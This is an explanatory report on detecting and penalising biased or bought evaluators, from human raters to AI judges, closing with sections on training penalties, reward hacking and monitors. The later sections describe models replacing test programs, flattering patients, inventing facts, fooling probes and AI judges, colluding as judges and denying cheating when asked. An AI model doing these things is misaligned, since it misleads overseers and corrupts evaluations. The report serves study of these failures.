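An AI judge with a learned leaning has no secret instructions to detect. Mohsin and Rahman tested something closer to that case by training the collusive goal into the model itself, without instructing it to collude. Their improved probe almost always ranked these agents above honest ones. But when its alarm threshold was set using agents instructed to collude, it also flagged between 21% and 28% of the honest committees. The probe trained on agents' choices flagged no honest committees, but it caught only 14% of the colluding ones.

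The agents were models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and one person wrote all the scenarios. The improved probe did no better than guessing on published examples of agents that had begun to collude openly without being told to. Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which a customer who rents a judge from an AI company doesn't have.

### How many of the flagged judges are guilty

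Even when a test is accurate, many of the raters it flags may be honest if few raters are dishonest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters have sold verdicts, and a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest raters. On average it flags 16 guilty raters and 9.8 innocent ones, so 38% of those flagged are innocent.

If only two raters in 1,000 (0.2%) have sold verdicts, the test flags on average 1.6 guilty raters and about 10 innocent ones. Only 14% of the flagged raters are guilty, although the test is as accurate as before. The table repeats the calculation for other tests, including ones with the detection rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured.

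| Test | Guilty share of those flagged, 2% bought | Guilty share of those flagged, 0.2% bought |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, 1% false alarms | 62% | 14% |
| Catches 45%, 1% false alarms | 48% | 8% |
| Catches 24%, 0.1% false alarms | 83% | 32% |
| Two independent tests, each catching 80% with 1% false alarms | 99% | 93% |

A test's flags are more trustworthy when it rarely accuses honest judges, even if it catches fewer cheats. The share of judges who are bought is usually unknown, so a tester should try several plausible values when calculating the chance that a flagged judge is bought.

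The last row assumes that the two tests are independent. If a rater honestly likes X's style, a second test that also measures favour to X will probably flag them again. If half of the innocent raters flagged by the first test also fail the second for this reason, the guilty share among raters who fail both falls from 99% to 72% when 2% of raters are bought, and from 93% to 20% when 0.2% are.

### Evidence that justifies an accusation

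How sure an accuser has to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If C is the harm of accusing an honest judge and B is the harm of leaving a bribed one in place, an accusation does more good than harm when the probability of guilt exceeds C/(C + B). If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as leaving a bribed judge in place, the threshold is 90%. A flag that is right 62% of the time is well below that, but it can justify a less harmful step, such as leaving the judge's scores for X out of the average while somebody investigates.

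The most useful further evidence is new data. When a tester searches many judges for the largest excess, some of those found will have extreme scores partly by luck, and their excess will shrink on a fresh batch of outputs. The tester should choose the batch, the comparison and the threshold beforehand, and include judges who aren't under suspicion. For an AI judge, the paired consequence test can supply some of the new data with little extra work. For people, the Chicago retest is a good model, because it tested the same pupils again without giving the suspected teachers another chance to cheat.

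Jacob and Levitt (2002) report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that the district retested about 120 classes and opened investigations into 29 of them. It later began disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. The classes to retest were chosen using statistics, and the district acted only after the second exam.

The district also retested four classes because of anonymous accusations. None had been suspicious enough for the researchers to select as likely cheats. Some of the tips may have been false, but the method also missed most moderate cheating, so a clean statistical record doesn't disprove a specific accusation.

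To show that a judge sold a verdict rather than just gave an unusual one, an investigator needs evidence of the incentive itself: a payment, a job discussion, a bet, or favouritism that began soon after one of these. The judge should also have a chance to answer, since they may be the only person who knows of an innocent explanation, such as having scored X's easier tasks. Their reasons for individual verdicts are weaker evidence either way, because people in Wu's experiment fluently defended choices they had never made.

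## What penalties do to raters and evaluators

A judge has an incentive to shade a verdict when b > p × F + c. A larger penalty F makes cheating less attractive, but only in proportion to p, the chance of being caught, and the judge can respond by making p smaller.

### Bigger penalties, quieter favours

Suppose a judge gains 50 from a slanted verdict and loses 10 from lying. The company under review can offer cash, which investigators discover 10% of the time, or a vague promise of a job next year, which they discover 1% of the time. The promise is worth 25 less to the judge because the company may not keep it, and the table includes that 25 in the judge's losses.

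| Penalty | Cost of taking cash | Cost of taking the promise | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 37 | Cash |
| 500 | 60 | 40 | The promise |
| 1,000 | 110 | 45 | The promise |
| 1,600 | 170 | 51 | Honesty |

Raising the penalty from 200 to 1,000 stops the cash payments but prevents no slanted verdicts. Someone reading the evaluator's accounts would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. Only a penalty above 1,500 deters the judge, and few raters have that much to lose. If investigators instead found 4% of the job promises, a penalty of 500 would be enough.

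A larger penalty also gives the judge more reason to hide the evidence. If routing the money through a friend costs the judge 15 and halves the chance of discovery from 10% to 5%, it saves the judge 5% of the penalty on average, so it is worth doing once the penalty exceeds 300. A penalty above that level therefore makes the investigators' job harder.

### Penalties for disagreeing

Most raters are never investigated. They are more likely to lose money, or their place on a project, because their labels differ from other people's. A bonus for matching a colleague tempts a rater in the minority to give the majority's answer. If the bonus is $0.50, and she expects 30% of her colleagues to share her view and the rest to hold the majority's, an honest answer earns her $0.20 less on average.

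A rater who dislikes lying may still answer honestly. If B is the bonus and c is what a false answer costs her conscience, she gives the majority's answer when the share of colleagues she expects to agree with her is below

½ − c/(2B)

If the rater in the example is offered a $0.50 bonus for agreement and values honesty at $0.10, she conforms when she expects less than 40% agreement with her honest answer. Doubling the bonus raises that threshold to 45%, and cutting it to $0.20 lowers the threshold to 25%, at which point she would stay honest. So a firm that responds to disagreement by raising the reward for agreement loses more minority opinions.

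Dismissing raters who often disagree with the majority also removes their opinions from the data. If a fifth of a firm's raters read half of all comparisons differently from everybody else, they match the majority about half the time, and a rule that drops anyone below 60% removes the whole group. Agreement then rises, and the firm may report this as better data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the standard agreement statistics encourage firms to remove such raters, and that this does most harm in judgements of toxicity and safety, which have no universally correct answer. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements, which can also raise agreement by making their labels more alike.

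Better modelling may not recover the disagreement that a penalty removes. Some researchers train models to predict each rater's labels separately instead of averaging them together. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models work better for people who tend to agree with others, while collecting more labels from a person was not significantly associated with better predictions. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that these models predict people with unusual opinions less well even without penalties.

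### Removing inconsistent raters

A firm could instead penalise raters for contradicting themselves. This looks fairer, because it wouldn't penalise someone for holding settled but unpopular views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels reflect no real preference. One rater in their data scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

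They examined what happens when a developer keeps only the consistent raters, using *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of requests to AI systems that 100 people in the United States had rated for harm from 0 to 100. For each rater and each theme, such as financial harm, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random)

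A rater who gives similar scores to requests on the same theme gets a ratio near 0, and one whose scores are unrelated to the theme gets about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues then drew groups of five raters and took the majority view on whether each request was harmful. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of the requests. According to their abstract, it also shifted mean ratings by over 13 points.

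The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged requests more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size and rated similar requests, dropping either one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 requests, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. These flips are hard to interpret because any change of raters will flip some close cases, and the comparison did not include a randomly chosen half to measure how many.

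Ghafouri and colleagues see the filter as a step towards repair. The less consistent raters were, the more lenient they tended to be (a correlation of −0.65). Carelessness alone should not produce this pattern, because careless raters' errors should be too high as often as too low. A developer that treats all labels alike may therefore train a model to tolerate more harm than its more consistent raters would accept. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

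But the ratio can make careful reading look like inconsistency. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request about drugs and 10 to every request about money. The scores don't vary within either theme, so the ratio is 0. Another rater gives 90 to requests about making drugs and 10 to requests about taking prescribed drugs safely, and likewise gives 90 to fraud and 10 to budgeting. This rater's ratio is about 1, which is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences, even though this rater read the requests more closely. A filter based on the ratio would keep the first rater, who judges by topic and may well be stricter on average, which could produce some of the 13-point gap.

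Other results also count against assuming that the filter improves the labels. *PluriHarms* found that models adapted to individual raters predicted harm ratings significantly better than models of the consensus, which couldn't happen if the disagreement were only noise. The inconsistency ratios were spread continuously, with no gap between good and bad raters, so any cut-off is arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels is any better. Until somebody does, a developer has no good reason to remove these raters. It can instead compute the labels with and without them, and ask more people to rate the requests whose labels change.

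Re-checking raters on identical items avoids the problem with themes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats identify people who answer at random, but they would miss a rater who takes money to favour company X, because that rater favours X both times.

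### Advisers who confess a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Disclosure seems a gentle alternative to punishment because the evaluator only has to state who pays it, and readers are expected to discount the report accordingly.

The 147 students in the experiment were either guessers or advisers. Guessers estimated the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and they always earned more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that the values lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for the guessers. Some advisers earned more when their guesser was accurate, and others when their guesser guessed too high. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results.

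| Advisers' pay | Average suggestion | Average exaggeration beyond their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | Under $1 |
| For high guesses, kept secret | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| For high guesses, stated on the advice | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. After the warning, a guesser had to subtract another $4 from the suggestion to get back to the advice they would have received without the warning. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount such advice too little. They suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect guessers to discount what they say, or because they feel free to once guessers have had fair warning.

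The effect on advisers has held up. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry of the same name, records a successful replication by Sunita Sah in 2019. However, Sah found little or no sign that the people receiving the advice discounted it more or guessed less accurately after disclosure.

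Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, faced sanctions, or followed a professional norm of putting clients first. They object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, since some advisers knew a narrow range for the true value and gave advice outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the objection applies strongly to AI evaluation, where a slanted report usually falls within the range that an honest evaluator might reach.

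Disclosure did help when advisers could turn down the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help a partner estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers had to accept pay that rewarded high guesses, disclosure backfired again, and their advice was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 without disclosure. Another group could choose between that pay and a smaller reward for accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, the average advice was 62 dots too high, and partners were right 14% of the time. When advisers had to disclose their choice, 33% accepted the conflict, the average advice was 8 dots too high, and partners were right 35% of the time. In a third experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory.

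So a disclosure rule for evaluators probably works best on ties that they can drop. An employee can sell shares in the company, as Barnes did, or put off job talks until after the report. Nobody can drop the hope of being invited back, and disclosing it might only make an evaluator feel excused. The rule also has to cover the relevant ties. Cain warns that people will avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. A checklist such as AEF-1, which asks only about simultaneous employment, gives a company a reason to wait and hire the evaluator the week after the evaluation.

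Competition doesn't replace disclosure in AI evaluation either. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But in AI evaluation the client is often the company under review, so competition may favour whichever evaluator is easiest to please.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty that everybody expects to pay can fail in a different way. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The table averages the study's figures for weekly late arrivals per centre.

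| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents could infer from the fine that nothing worse would follow. The contract hadn't specified a consequence for lateness, so until then parents had to allow for something serious, such as the centre refusing their child. The paper's title points to another reading, in which the fine turned a teacher's favour into a service that parents could buy.

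Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres, with records for each family, in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness again rose after the fine and didn't fall when it ended, and the families who were late most often at the start increased their lateness most. However, when other researchers described the day-care situation to online participants in 2020, the participants said they would be late less often with a fine, and they went back to their earlier answers once it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that a fine will backfire.

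A labelling firm that fines raters can easily put a price on mistakes by accident. Suppose it pays $1.50 per comparison, makes 5% of the comparisons planted items, and deducts $5 for each planted item a rater gets wrong. A careful rater who does ten comparisons an hour and gets one planted item in ten wrong earns $15 an hour and loses an average of $0.25 in fines. A hurried rater who does thirty and gets one in three wrong earns $45 and loses $2.50. Hurrying still pays far better, and raters who had feared dismissal now know that each mistake caught costs them $5.

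For careful work to pay as well as rushed work, the deduction would have to be about $67. A careful rater would then face a $67 deduction about once every 20 hours, an average loss of $3.33 an hour, or over a fifth of her wage. If careful raters got only one planted item in fifty wrong, a $61 deduction would be enough, and their average loss would fall to about $0.61 an hour. Making planted items easier therefore protects honest raters far more than reducing the deduction does.

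*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule from a model of a company that can check only some of a rater's work. The check questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. The company pays a bonus to raters whose estimated quality passes a statistical test on these questions, so it doesn't have to announce a price for each careless answer. In experiments, the questions were better at revealing raters' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option. Like other planted items, though, they give little protection against slanted verdicts on close comparisons.

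### What honest evaluators lose

A penalty also threatens people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a firm checks each rater once a week with a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest people. If the checks are independent, an honest rater has a 41% chance of at least one false accusation within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). This risk gives honest raters a strong reason to label cautiously and never stand out.

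Outside evaluators have more to lose from an honest mistake. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that a model is dangerous. If she would lose 500 from a false alarm, through lawsuits or lost access, and nothing from a finding of "inconclusive", then publishing her real opinion has an expected loss of 0.2 × 500 = 100. She may choose the vaguer verdict, which nobody can later prove wrong. This argument is theoretical, and it is unknown how often evaluators soften reports for this reason. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid make a related point in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), warning that aggressive sanctions could discourage legitimate cooperation among AI agents. An organisation that punishes evaluators should therefore punish concealed payments and false declarations, but not a wrong conclusion if the evaluator showed the evidence for it.

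Strict rules on past employment would exclude many of the people who understand these systems. Bak-Coleman's examples of loopholes include Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce. Readers of that evaluation should know about his earlier work. But someone who has seen how a company tests a model knows what its tests leave out, and a ban would waste that knowledge.

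The American heart associations whose rules Bak-Coleman recommends make a useful compromise by letting panel members whose ties bar them from voting still take part in the discussion. An evaluator could likewise let a former employee of the company explain its systems and suggest tests, while someone else decides what the results mean. The former employee might still persuade the others, so the report should name that person and describe what they did.

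### Re-checks, confessions and appeals

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, where a package of changes that included random re-checks greatly reduced false reports. Re-checks raise the chance of being caught, so the penalty can stay small. The psychological research that Gneezy and Rustichini review also supports this approach, since it finds that punishment works best when it is certain and immediate. It also finds that people get used to a fixed punishment.

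The day-care fine was small and certain, but it failed. It differed from the Gujarat package in at least one important way. Parents learned that the fine was the only penalty for lateness, while an auditor in Gujarat faced a second reading that could expose every false report. A firm that wants small penalties for raters could publish a scale that runs from retraining to a lost bonus to removal from the project, so that raters know the first penalty isn't the worst. This design fits the evidence but hasn't been tested on raters.

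Leniency works by making the two sides of a deal afraid of each other. As Idowu and colleagues describe it, competition authorities do not punish the first cartel member to confess to price-fixing. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the scheme. Its fine would have been about €1.2 billion.

Leniency for whoever confesses first could also apply to a bought verdict, which always has a buyer and a seller. Suppose the penalty is 300 and investigators discover one cash payment in ten. A judge who expects to gain 50 will accept, since the expected penalty is 30 and other costs are 10, for a total of 40. If either side can escape punishment by confessing first, and the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer will do so, the chance of being caught rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. The total cost is then 84 + 10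 = 94, and the judge will refuse. Leniency could also deter a secret job promise, because the company that made it can reveal it too. A large penalty helps here, since each side avoids more by confessing. But leniency has no effect when an evaluator merely hopes for a job that nobody has mentioned, because there is no one else who could confess.

Leniency might also help with raters who use chatbots. A rater who would lose the job by admitting it has a reason to keep quiet and leave the bad labels in the data. If a firm let raters mark these labels, paid them for their other work and gave them one warning, it could at least remove the marked labels. Some raters would admit only to what they expected the firm to find.

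People outside the deal may also know about it. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to provide safe channels for reporting breaches of EU law and to protect those who use them from retaliation. Some American schemes pay informants a share of the fines, and Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that this substantially increases the number of high-quality tips. These schemes cover employees and financial markets, and their effect on labelling work is unknown. A rater may not know which company ordered the labels, and can lose the work without explanation. An evaluator's former employee may have signed a promise not to criticise a company, as Barnes did when she left OpenAI. To be of much use, protection would have to cover contractors and override such promises.

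A signed declaration makes all of this easier to enforce. Firms bidding for public contracts sometimes have to certify that they haven't consulted their rivals. The certificate doesn't prevent a secret agreement, but a false certificate is easier to prosecute than the agreement itself. An evaluator could similarly sign a statement that nobody on the team has discussed a job with the company. If the statement were false, an investigator would have to prove a lie rather than a subtle bias. Cain and Banker's review found that disclosure restrains advisers best in those circumstances.

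Anyone accused needs a way to appeal, and a good appeal is a fresh test. If it cleared nine out of ten wrongly flagged raters, an honest rater's chance of a lasting false accusation within a year would fall from 41% to about 5%. A retest also works where reviewers can't explain their suspicions, as on the projects Cox described. The rater labels a new batch of items under supervision, the firm compares the results with the suspect batch, and someone other than the accuser decides. The firm should keep paying the rater during the wait, or an innocent person who can't afford the delay will leave.

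## What penalties do to a model in training

A rater who sells a verdict risks losing work, and some raters would feel bad about it. A model in training has no job to lose and no conscience. If a flaw in the judge gives a wrong answer a high score, the model only has to produce that answer by chance a few times before training starts to reinforce it.

Researchers call the result reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. The models knew users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so developers can't find out by asking a model whether it will cheat.

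### A penalty is another score to exploit

The obvious remedy is to watch for cheating with a monitor, meaning a model or program that looks for signs of it, and to subtract something when the monitor is suspicious:

penalised reward = task reward − w × m

Here m is the monitor's suspicion score, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer and a successful cheat each earn 3 before any penalty, and w is 3. A cheat that the monitor scores at 0.9 earns 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, while one that it scores at 0.1 earns 3 − 0.3 = 2.7.

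The cheating may then stop, because honest answers now earn more reward. It may continue openly, because the penalty is too small or too rare to outweigh the reward. Or it may continue undetected, because cheats that the monitor misses keep their full reward and become more common. The monitor's suspicion scores fall both when cheating stops and when it goes undetected, so a developer who watches only those scores can't tell which has happened.

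A model can learn to hide its cheating without planning to. If one cheat in fifty happens to look innocent, training rewards that one and penalises the rest, so the model learns to cheat that way.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Much of the concern about concealment comes from an OpenAI experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2025 as *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had an AI monitor read a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, and lowered the model's reward when the monitor flagged that reasoning as suspicious. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) write in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that such penalties can fail to suppress the cheating and can obscure the reasoning.

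A chain of thought is useful to a monitor because the model often writes its plan there. Once training has punished such plans, the chain of thought is weaker evidence about everything else the model does, and a clean-looking record may wrongly reassure people. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

Wong and colleagues cite 2026 work by Drori and others suggesting that a penalty can obscure a model's reasoning even when it applies only to the final answer.

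### Three tasks that invite cheating

Wong and colleagues studied what determines whether a penalty works. They built three tasks in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to cheat unprompted.

| Task | What earned a reward | How the model could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the test program with its own |
| Answering patients | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess | Flatter the patient |
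| Writing short biographies | Number of facts, share of them that are true, and quality of writing | Invent facts |

Wong and colleagues used the programming task for most of the experiments, running each set-up ten times with the training data in a different order. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activity. A run counted as cheating if cheats outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in cheating.

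The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe of the model's internal activity, trained on examples from other tasks. The other was an AI judge that was given the task and a general description of reward hacking, but not the particular loophole. At setup, both flagged about 5% of honest answers. When each flag carried a penalty, most runs still ended in cheating, and the models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

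### How heavy a penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues calculated the average reward for cheating under a monitor that is right 90% of the time. Code that passes the tests earns 3.5, whether or not it cheats, and each flag subtracts 3. A cheat therefore earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When cheating usually began, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. Honest attempts earn more, so training should favour them.

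The same calculation works for other monitors. Let d be the share of cheats that the monitor flags, f the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake, and s the share of problems that the model can solve. Honest attempts earn more when

(d − f) × w > 3 × (1 − s)

The table shows how large d − f has to be. A perfect monitor scores 1, so no monitor can meet a requirement above 1.

| Penalty weight w | Model solves 20% | Model solves 35% | Model solves 49% |
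|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

At a weight of 1.5, cheating still gains reward on balance, even if the monitor catches every cheat and never accuses an honest answer. Experiments by Wong and colleagues fit this. They tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct answer, the three weights in the table, and varied how readily the monitor raised a flag. Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating at all. The model cheated openly, without first learning to evade the monitor, and gained reward overall despite occasional penalties, much as the parents in Haifa kept arriving late when the day-care centres charged a small fine.

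Cheating that continues despite a penalty is therefore not proof of concealment. A developer who sees it should first check whether the penalty ever made honest work the better choice.

The table also suggests that easier problems help because a model that can solve more of them has less to gain from cheating. When Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average in the 400-step runs. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems changed little, so the easier problems did not just delay the cheating.

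These sums leave out some of the training process. The method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so the size of a reward matters less than whether it is higher than the others in the group. A model also can't learn a cheat that it never tries.

### How cheats got past the monitors

A heavier penalty suppresses more cheating, but it also increases the reward a model can gain by misleading the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured what share of the early reward came from the penalty. When that share was larger, fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), and the model's internal activity shifted more in ways that lowered the probe's score, though this second correlation was much weaker (−0.24).

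The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first produced cheats that the probe had scored wrongly from the start. Later, once cheating had become its dominant behaviour, its internal activity changed so that the probe rated the same text as less suspicious. A developer who examines only the finished model sees both effects at once, and could wrongly conclude that the model began by disguising its internal activity.

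A probe trained on this cheat did better. Wong and colleagues collected examples from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and repeated the runs with it. None ended in cheating, and the internal activity didn't shift. In seven further runs the probe still suppressed the cheating, but the activity shifted about as much as it had with the general probe. The task results in those runs looked good even though the monitor had become less reliable.

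The AI judge was easier to mislead. Cheats that came with an explanation were more likely to get past it, and the share of cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in monitored ones. No single feature of this kind accounts for much, since each had a correlation of 0.12 or less with the judge's errors. Evasion also worked against judges that had played no part in the training. After three runs against one judge, its accuracy had fallen by 43% and that of three other judges by 30% to 34%, so a second opinion from a different AI model is less independent than it seems.

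A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. The researchers simulated monitors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random, so that the errors had no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real ones that were at least as accurate before training. Four AI judges scored about the same on a test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The model trained against the most capable judge solved 19.4% of the problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against the least capable.

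### What the penalties cost

A penalty can damage the model's ability to do the task. Wong and colleagues tried a penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's suspicion score, scaled to twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers, and its internal activity changed in a way that lowered the score. The penalty was so large that lowering the score affected the reward more than solving problems did.

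One alternative is to discard flagged answers, so that they earn neither a reward nor a penalty. The model then gets no signal about how to lower the monitor's suspicion. With probes, this completely stopped the shift in the model's internal activity, but cheats that the probe had missed from the start could still spread. Discarding flagged answers brought no benefit with AI judges.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors quicker to raise a flag, added easier problems, used a stronger AI judge and discarded the answers that probes flagged. The table shows the change relative to training without a monitor.

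| Task and monitor | Change in cheating (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Patients, probe | −22.4 |
| Patients, AI judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | −9 |
| Biographies, AI judge | −86.2 |

On the patients' questions, both improved monitors brought cheating down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, and the judge caused no measurable drop. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the false claims that the model learned to produce, compared with 68% of those in the probe's own training data.

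Even so, Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully removed cheating without some loss of performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful task design. They used one small model and loopholes they already understood. A larger model might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways, and a developer who doesn't know the loophole can't measure the true rate of cheating.

### Repairing the judge before training

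A developer can also look for flaws in the judge and repair them before training begins. An AI judge may have dozens of flaws, so the developer needs to know which the model will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple answer. A flaw can spread only if the model produces the answer that exploits it and the judge accepts that answer, so they multiply the two rates:

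exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers that use the flaw) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

With 256 answers per step, three imaginary flaws might look like this.

| Flaw | Share of the model's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 3% | 10% | 0.8 |

Ranking by exposure puts A first for repair, since it collects rewards fastest. Someone who tested only the judge would start with B, and someone who looked only at the model's habits would start with C.

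Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model learning mathematics, with AI judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. The flaws were strings such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct, which some judges accepted as right answers. They calculated the exposure of 14 flaws before training. A flaw took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two.

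Exposure has a smaller advantage over the judge's acceptance rate alone on the broader question of which flaws cause any trouble. It ranked a flaw that took over above one that didn't 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the acceptance rate. A developer who can test only the judge still learns a good deal about which flaws cause trouble.

Overall accuracy was again a poor guide to whether models would exploit a judge. One judge was right more often than another (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three of their runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge made its few errors on strings that the models produced.

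Repairing only the worst flaw delays the problem only briefly. In two 300-step runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had previously taken over, but another replaced it with a delay of just 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicts only which flaw spreads first. In three of four further runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more readily overtook the first before training ended, even though its initial exposure was low. The developer therefore has to repair every flaw that the judge often accepts and the model sometimes produces, then measure again.

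The measurement uses only about 5% as many answers as one training run. But it covers only flaws that somebody has already listed, so a hidden answer check during training is still necessary for the rest. The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because the model almost never produced these strings by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers) and the researchers had to teach it to. Newer judges may have fewer such flaws. Of two released in 2026, one accepted essentially only the lone bracket, and the other accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems.

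As in the programming task, the outcome depended on how hard the problems were. None of the flaws took over when the model trained on easy problems. On hard problems, an accepted cheat is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly.

### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns reward hacking, such as fooling a programming test, can also begin to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible cheats and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. They also measured six kinds of misconduct unrelated to the programming score. All six measures rose at about the point when the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of its attempts.

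In a comparison run on the same tasks, a penalty discouraged the cheating and none of the six measures rose. This is the best argument for penalties, because a penalty that stops the cheating also seems to stop its further effects. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a penalty only hides the cheating.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to change the instructions. When the training prompt told the model that the exploit was acceptable, it still learned to exploit the tests, but other misconduct spread much less. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disregard what people want in general, and that permission to cheat prevents this. The developer still ends up with a model that hasn't learned to do the task, so the remedy only limits the damage from a loophole that nobody has managed to close.

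One objection is that the researchers had to teach the model how to cheat. They found the same spread whether it learned this from training documents or from its prompt, but Wong and colleagues point out that such preparation may affect how well the results carry over to ordinary training.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested the spread more directly by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did little harm, then giving it tasks where cheating would do serious harm. It cheated successfully on 78% of them, up from 28%. After training only on tasks without oversight, GPT-4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks where cheating required it to evade oversight, up from 23%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so part of the increase may reflect practice at one type of puzzle. Without any such training, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and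 o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks that involved both serious harm and evading oversight.

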